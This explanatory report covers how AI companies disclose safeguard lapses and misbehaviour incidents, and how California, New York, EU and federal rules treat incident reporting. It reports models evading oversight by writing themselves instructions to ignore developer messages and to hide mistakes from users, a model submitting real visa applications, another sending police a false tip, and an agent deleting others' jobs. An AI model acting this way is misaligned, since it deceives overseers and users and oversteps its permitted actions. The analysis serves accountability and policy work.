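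Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, could have asked for a review anyway. Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports on 29 April 2026, around the time the gap ended. The trust had not requested one when Anthropic published the August report. thezvi wants it to do so next time at the latest. METR's later review did not cover biological weapons.

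A review of the February report's section on biological weapons might have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms and a reviewer who only checked its reasoning would have had no reason to think of them. Hands-on access would probably have worked better. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, found several new vulnerabilities. With the same amount of time and a list of every route to the model, a reviewer would have had a good chance of finding a route that 50,000 people used.

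### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The contractor gap was a missing safeguard that nobody had documented. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a working safeguard that it described in the system card, but it did not notify users whose answers got worse because of it. After complaints, Anthropic withdrew the safeguard within two days.

One security argument for hiding such a safeguard is that attackers who see a refusal know the prompt failed and can try another. If they receive a subtly worse answer instead, they may not notice, and might waste weeks following it. Readers of the system card would learn that the safeguard exists, but not which answers it had affected.

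But harmless users can't tell when the safeguard has triggered either, and there are far more of them. Suppose it triggers on 1,000 exchanges and ten are from attackers. The other 990 are from harmless users, who may rely on a poor answer or decide that the model is bad at their work. With a visible notice, they could rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Without one, researchers who test the model also can't separate its real ability from the effect of the safeguard.

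Hiding a safeguard also makes its failures harder to detect. If thousands of users normally see a notice and it stops appearing, some of them may mention it, but nobody outside the company would know that a hidden safeguard had stopped working. For these reasons, telling users each time a safeguard acts seems the better policy for a widely used model, even though it gives attackers some feedback.

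### OpenAI's six incidents and its deadlines

OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosure in September 2026, after outsiders exposed an incident it had not made public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found on DSEwiki, a German software wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

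OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. The company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Axios, 2026).

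Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which draws on the Axios story, describes OpenAI's disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

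The framework covers the behaviour of models, not lapses in the safeguards around them. It applies to unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An incident can qualify at any stage from development to deployment, even if it caused no harm.

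A gap like Anthropic's would therefore fall outside the framework. The model did nothing unauthorised when it answered the contractors, because people had chosen the setting at fault. A broken classifier would qualify only if a model's misbehaviour revealed it. OpenAI is also working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, but those reports would not necessarily reach the public.

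In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model inserted instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another incident, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 9 August as the discovery date for the first incident and 9 July for the second. OpenAI discovered others on 25 May. It took 38, 69 and 114 days respectively to publish them. Even the shortest delay included about 27 business days, more than twice the longer of the new targets. OpenAI did not break a promise, because the targets did not exist when it found these incidents, but it will have to publish much faster to meet them.

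The next table compares these disclosures with the two from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

| | Contractor gap | Stolen key | OpenAI's six incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | A setting that turned off blocking and logging | A flaw in a data collection platform | Model behaviour, described case by case |
| Duration | Eleven months | Several weeks | Discovery dates for individual cases |
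| Scale | 133 million exchanges | A few contractors | Some counts, such as 27 summaries, but no overall rate |
| Evidence of harm | Search of stored transcripts | Review of logs | Described case by case |
| Repair | Gap ended in April, method unclear | Contained within 90 minutes of the tip | OpenAI may publish before a full repair |
| Delay before publication | 106 to 135 days after the gap ended | 106 to 135 days after the tip | From 38 days to 114 or more after discovery |

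Anthropic's account of the gap is the most useful of these for judging risk, because its totals let outsiders calculate what the search could have missed. OpenAI's accounts are vivid, but the company warned that they do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI's process is faster if it meets its targets. Ideally, labs would publish a short notice within days and the totals later.

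Other companies have published less about their safeguards. The Next Web found no disclosure comparable to Anthropic's from rivals including Google, Meta and xAI. Google's researchers published miss rates for their probes, but these come from tests, not from a live product. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, like Anthropic, disclosed incidents of model misbehaviour months after they happened. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If so, it is unclear who would investigate and report a classifier failure.

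### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

A company has a good reason to keep a gap in its safeguards secret until the gap is fixed. Suppose the company needs a week to connect a classifier to an unguarded route, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding the route in that time. Announcing the gap on the first day might raise that chance to 50%. The public can do very little to protect itself during that week, so an early announcement would add risk and bring almost no benefit.

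This argument no longer applies once the company closes the gap, because nobody can use a route that now has a classifier. The exception is that an attacker who learns that contractors had unguarded access at one company might look for the same weakness at another. The company can reduce this risk by warning its competitors privately first. Anthropic already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which in 2026 announced plans to share information with organisations beyond its members. A private warning might justify delaying public disclosure by a few weeks, but hardly by several months.

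The company may also want to finish searching for misuse before announcing the gap, because an early estimate can be badly wrong and a correction may cause more alarm than the original announcement. But it can publish the dates and the affected route before it knows whether anyone misused the gap. OpenAI accepts a similar compromise in its new framework. According to Financial Express, it had waited to collect several incidents before publishing, but now intends to release reports even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour.

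A prompt disclosure can lead other companies to check their own systems, as when events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its old evaluation records. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began that search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest incident it found dated from April. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed that incident for about three months.

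The same reasoning applies to the contractor gap. Suppose another company had a gap that also left 400,000 exchanges a day unchecked, and would have closed it the day it read about Anthropic's. If Anthropic had published on 30 April instead of 14 August, that company's classifiers would have checked about 42 million more exchanges. No other company is publicly known to have had such a gap.

People also need to know about a lapse to judge a company's other claims. Between April and August, Anthropic released Fable 5, argued with the US government about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and brought the model back with a new classifier. The contractor gap was relevant to whether Anthropic could be sure that a classifier covered all the traffic it was supposed to cover, although the gap involved older classifiers and would not have shown that the new ones were weak. Readers who relied on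 the "very low" rating also did not know that Anthropic had a reason to change it.

Companies may fear that critics will punish them for being honest. The letter from Rep. Casar's office supports this fear, because it calls Anthropic's answers about the testing incidents "troubling on its own terms" and uses Anthropic's dates to argue that the company might never have found the incidents by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog also accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is partly about a passage in OpenAI's safety report that explains why the company considered extra safeguards unnecessary. Critics can also use OpenAI's admission that it has no definitive way to measure the ability on which that explanation depends.

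The company's incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let $C_d$ be the cost of disclosing a lapse, $C_e$ the cost if someone else exposes it, and $q$ the chance that someone does. A company that considers only its own interests will disclose if

$$C_d < q \times C_e$$

OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a public website, so $q$, the chance that outsiders would discover the problem, was high, and researchers did find the posts. A gap in classifier coverage leaves no trace outside the company once it is closed. If $q$ is 5% for such a gap, a company that considers only its own interests would disclose it only if being exposed would do the company more than 20 times as much harm as disclosing it. This may be why the public has heard so much more about misbehaving agents than about missing classifiers.

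Employees can raise $q$ by reporting what they know. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff who suspect violations of its safety commitments, but those reports stay inside the company. Critics who treat a company that discloses a failure as harshly as one that conceals it raise $C_d$ without raising $C_e$, which will lead to fewer disclosures.

There is little sign so far that disclosing the contractor gap did Anthropic much harm. Most journalists led with something else, and thezvi's opinion of the company improved moderately. But other companies may conclude that Anthropic's rivals, who disclosed nothing comparable, suffered no harm at all.

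### What computer security can teach

Computer security has an established practice for timing disclosure, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, then publishes the flaw after an agreed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not a repair is ready. The delay protects users while the maker prepares the repair, and the deadline pressures the maker to finish it.

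Anthropic has a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws, offers bounties for attacks on its classifiers and gives users an address for reporting jailbreaks. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

Coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks fairly well, since an outsider often finds them and the company can then train a classifier against them. But a method that works on one company's model may work on others too. If five companies need 2, 5, 9, 20 and 60 days to repair their classifiers, a researcher who wants to protect everyone has to wait 60 days to publish. And because a repair can miss variations of the attack, publication may never be completely safe.

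The comparison is much less apt for a coverage gap that the company has already closed.

| | Flaw in installed software | Jailbreak | Closed coverage gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who usually finds it | Outside researchers or the maker | Outside researchers or the company | The company, if anyone |
| Who has to install the repair | Every user | The company | The company |
| What attackers gain from publication after the repair | A way into computers without the update | Ideas for variations | Almost nothing |
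| Who can publish if the company stays silent | The researcher | The researcher | Perhaps an employee |

When a software company releases a patch, many customers take weeks to install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn how to break into computers that don't have it yet. That is a good reason to withhold the details for a while. Anthropic runs its classifiers on computers that it or its cloud partners control, so users have nothing to install, and the gap is closed for everyone once engineers have repaired every route.

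Coordinated disclosure works because the researcher will publish after the deadline with or without the software maker's consent. When a company finds and closes a gap in its own safeguards, no outsider is waiting to publish, so the company can postpone the announcement until it suits its schedule.

A 90-day limit would be generous for such a gap, because it allows time for a repair that the company has already made. Even so, if the contractor gap ended on 30 April and Anthropic knew about it at the time, the 90 days would have expired on 29 July, 16 days before Anthropic published its account.

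## What the law requires to be reported

California gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the 90 days common in computer security, but they apply only to events that the law defines as incidents, and most of the definitions require that someone has already been hurt. A company that finds a classifier switched off but no sign of misuse may therefore have nothing to report, though it may still have broken other legal duties, such as the duty to follow its own published safety rules.

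### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state to "trust but verify" by letting companies design their own safety practices and checking what they claim. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

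A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
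4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example. On a strict reading, a weapon that injured 40 people would not count under the second heading, even if a model had helped to make it.

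If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline also excludes dangerous lapses that don't qualify as critical safety incidents.

The public doesn't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces both clauses. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of only anonymised and aggregated information. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the 2025 expert report had suggested that the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

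The state's attorney general enforces the act, and BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act identifies large developers by revenue, as California's law does, instead of by computing power, as before.

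Reports under New York's RAISE Act will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. This office can also make rules, so it may be able to clarify what companies have to report (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Hochul's office said companies can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can enforce the act, but private citizens can't sue under it.

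The version of the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered more than the amended act does. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a reportable "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. One listed example was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The amended act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and its list of what a report must contain matches California's almost word for word.

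The 72-hour reporting period may also start at different times under the two versions. In the earlier version, it began when a company learned of an incident or had facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo on the amendments, which starts the period when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a company learns the main facts on 1 March but doesn't conclude until 10 April that they amount to an incident. It would have to report by 4 March under the earlier version, and by 13 April under the memo's wording.

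The final act also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, does include audits. For a classifier lapse, audits could matter more than a reporting deadline, because a company can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. But an auditor would have to examine the traffic as well as the company's documents to find a route that nobody had listed.

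### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

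A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough to meet this definition, whereas California's second heading applies only to a catastrophe.

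Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter replaces the act's "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report: 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies send these reports to regulators rather than to the public.

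The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum in California.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ training operations | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Systemic-risk models, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
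| First report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours after the company determines there was an incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

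### The contractor gap under these laws

Suppose Anthropic's contractor gap happened again in 2027, with all of these laws in force and again no clear sign of misuse. Whether each law would require a report is a matter of interpretation, because no regulator or court is publicly known to have applied these laws to a case like this.

Under California law, the gap would not be a critical safety incident. The first three kinds of incident require injury or other harm, and the search found none. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer, and this gap arose because a person chose the wrong setting. The theft of the API key would not qualify either, because the contractors did not get the model's weights, and even stealing the weights would count only if it led to death or injury.

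The result would probably be the same under New York's amended act, assuming its definition follows California's as closely as its reporting rules do. The act's 2025 version could well have covered the gap, because switching off both blocking and logging for 50,000 people looks like a critical failure of technical controls. A company could still have argued that the failure did not suggest a real chance of critical harm.

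The EU's definition is broader, but it also requires that the malfunction led to harm. A separate duty in the Code of Practice comes closer to covering malfunctions that caused no harm. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds. The code gives near misses as an example of what can require an update. If the explanation relied on classifiers that didn't run on one route to the model, the company would probably have to tell the AI Office, although it would have more time than for a serious incident.

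| Duty | Needs actual harm? | Would it cover the contractor gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: report critical safety incidents | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | No |
| New York, 2025 version: report safety incidents | No | Quite possibly |
| New York, as amended: report critical safety incidents | Probably as in California | Probably not |
| EU: report serious incidents | Yes | No |
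| EU Code of Practice: update the model report | No | Probably |
| California: comply with the published framework | No | Depends on what the framework promises |
| California: make no misleading statements about risk | No | Only if the statement was unreasonable or in bad faith |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which covers biological threats and the response to safety incidents. If that framework promises classifiers on every route to the model, the contractor gap violated it, and the attorney general could seek a penalty even if no one was harmed. The original gap could count as a violation only from January to April 2026, because the law was not in force before January.

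Anthropic's promise to disclose noteworthy deviations is in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company says can go further than the law. Unless the compliance framework also includes the promise, Anthropic could apparently break it without violating this part of SB 53.

The contractor platforms may also fall between two of the act's categories, deployment and internal use. Under SB 53, a company doesn't "deploy" a model when it gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it, which describes the contractors' work well. A framework that requires safeguards on deployed models might therefore not cover these platforms. The act also requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use and send the state a summary of their assessments, by default every three months. But it doesn't define internal use, and a company could argue that 50,000 people recruited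 by outside vendors aren't internal users. Anthropic's engineers may have treated the platforms as internal when they applied the setting. If so, the company would find it awkward to argue the opposite to a regulator.

This ambiguity would be worth fixing even if nothing else in the law changed, because contractors often work with a model's safeguards reduced and can far outnumber employees.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith seems easy to show, since Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it rated the risk very low in February 2026. It's less clear whether the rating was reasonable, because a regulator could argue that a company should check a route with 50,000 users before rating the risk. Anthropic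 could answer that "very low" wasn't materially false, since the gap very probably didn't raise real-world risk.

The ban applies to making statements and doesn't clearly require a company to correct an old one. After Anthropic learned of the gap, any new claim that its classifiers covered all traffic would have been much harder to defend than the February rating. Saying nothing would have been legally safer, so the ban creates a poor incentive if the aim is to inform the public.

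An employee who knew about the gap would have some protection for reporting it. SB 53 bars companies from punishing covered employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns inside the company.

### Federal demands in autumn 2026

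On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the accord's principles as voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding". A company that ignored them would risk angering the administration, but the accord sets no fine.

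The government became more demanding ten days later, after Anthropic reported what some of its models had done during testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder, claiming to remember seeing a man who matched the description.

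On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had set up that week, responded with a public statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. The task force requires AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm, and it calls this "not optional". It also tells Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations.

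The statement is worded like an order, but it cites no statute or regulation and names no penalty. Later events also suggest that it created no new legal duty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which would make little sense if reporting were already mandatory. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

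Companies have practical reasons to comply anyway. In June the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline with almost no notice. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. That power could cover false claims about safeguards, whatever the status of the October statement.

The demand probably doesn't cover a classifier lapse. The statement doesn't define "incident", so a cautious company could report almost anything. But under it, companies are supposed to work with the affected systems and remedy the harm, and after the contractor gap there was no affected system and no known harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as covering "rogue behavior" by the companies' products. That description doesn't fit a model that answers a contractor's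 question because nobody switched on the classifier.

A federal guide published on 16 October makes this distinction more precisely. The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it as voluntary advice for companies that train and test AI agents. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, whereas the state laws require harm. The guide excludes actions that an adversary directs, for example through a prompt injection.

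The guide also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Among the lapses at Anthropic, the closest to a control incident or near miss is the agent that deleted other people's computing jobs while running unmonitored. The contractor gap fits neither definition, because its danger came from what people might ask the model for.

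The task force's reporting system may cover more. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is designing it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic ranks a route to a model with no classifier as worse than a jailbreak, so it would be odd to require reports of jailbreaks but not of such routes. But the drafters of the rules would have to think of these routes, and public discussion in the autumn was mostly about misbehaving agents.

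The federal definitions could also affect state law. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If the office approved a standard that covered only misbehaving models, a company might be able to meet New York's reporting requirement without reporting a failure that helped human attackers.

### Reports and enforcement so far

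As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known critical safety incident reports filed in California or fines under SB 53. This is weak evidence of how many incidents occurred, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. The watchdog complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the company's compliance with its own framework, not a failure to report an incident.

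Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after the law passed. In *Trust but Verify*, they call it a critical first step, but say California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the California office that receives the reports, so the authors know the system well but aren't entirely detached from it.

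Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is harsher in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The contractor gap supports this criticism, since none of the three would likely have found it before Anthropic did.

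OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would be useful after the summer's break-ins, but it again concerns what models do by themselves and wouldn't show whether the safeguards against human misuse are working.

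### Reporting lapses that harmed nobody

The main argument for reporting harmless lapses is that there are many more of them to learn from. Suppose ten companies each have two serious lapses a year, and each lapse has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack. Regulators would receive 20 reports a year if the law covered every serious lapse, but only one every 50 years on average if it covered only those that led to an attack. If five of the 20 involved contractor platforms, regulators could tell every company to check the contractor platforms it uses.

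Aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA collects reports of close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA can't punish anyone, so people can report a mistake without going to the agency that could take away their licence.

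The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft under common rules, so they can usually learn from one another's mistakes. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and a setting that fails at one may not exist at another. Pilots also tend to notice a near collision, whereas a company can run for months without noticing that a classifier is off. Still, any of these companies could have a gap in classifier coverage.

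If the law required companies to report every safeguard failure, regulators would receive too many reports to pick out the important ones, because every classifier misses some harmful exchanges and brief outages are routine. A threshold would solve most of this problem. For example, a law could require a report whenever a safeguard named in the company's framework fails to check 100,000 exchanges that it should have checked. The contractor platforms would have passed that threshold in about six hours.

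An agency would still need people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. The federal government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. An agency with similar limits might be able to review 20 reports a year, but probably not 2,000.

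Companies also worry that a candid report could be used against them. Hoefer points out that it may show exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Attackers could also use some of it if the failure hadn't been fixed. California exempts the reports from public records law, which helps keep them from attackers but doesn't keep them from prosecutors. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can also pass incident reports to other authorities, so a company has to assume that the office that might fine it will read its report. Companies would probably report more frankly if receiving reports were kept separate from enforcement, as it is in aviation.

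This protection needs a limit. If reporting a failure made a company immune from any penalty, the company could neglect its safeguards and simply report each failure. Aviation rules address this by excluding deliberate violations and crimes. An AI law could likewise protect a company that promptly reports an honest mistake, but not one that ignored a known gap in its safeguards for months.

The most serious problem is that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for safeguard failures. California's deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, and New York's apparently from when the company decides that one has occurred. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it has an unknown gap, and that reporting one would cost it $20 million in lost business and legal fees. Searching would then cost it an expected $2 million plus staff time. If it doesn't search,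 it has nothing to report and can't be accused of hiding a gap it didn't know about.

The Philadelphia case shows how long that first delay can be. The model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a strict deadline for reporting after discovery would have shortened the total delay only slightly. For the contractor gap, a 15-day deadline could at most have moved the disclosure from August to the spring, and would not have shortened the months before anyone noticed the gap.

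If a law only requires companies to report the lapses they find, a company can avoid trouble by not looking. The law therefore also has to require companies to look. They could run regular test prompts on every route and count the exchanges that no classifier checked, which would cost a large company little and be easy for an auditor to verify. A company that skipped the required tests would then be breaking the law whether or not its safeguards had a gap.
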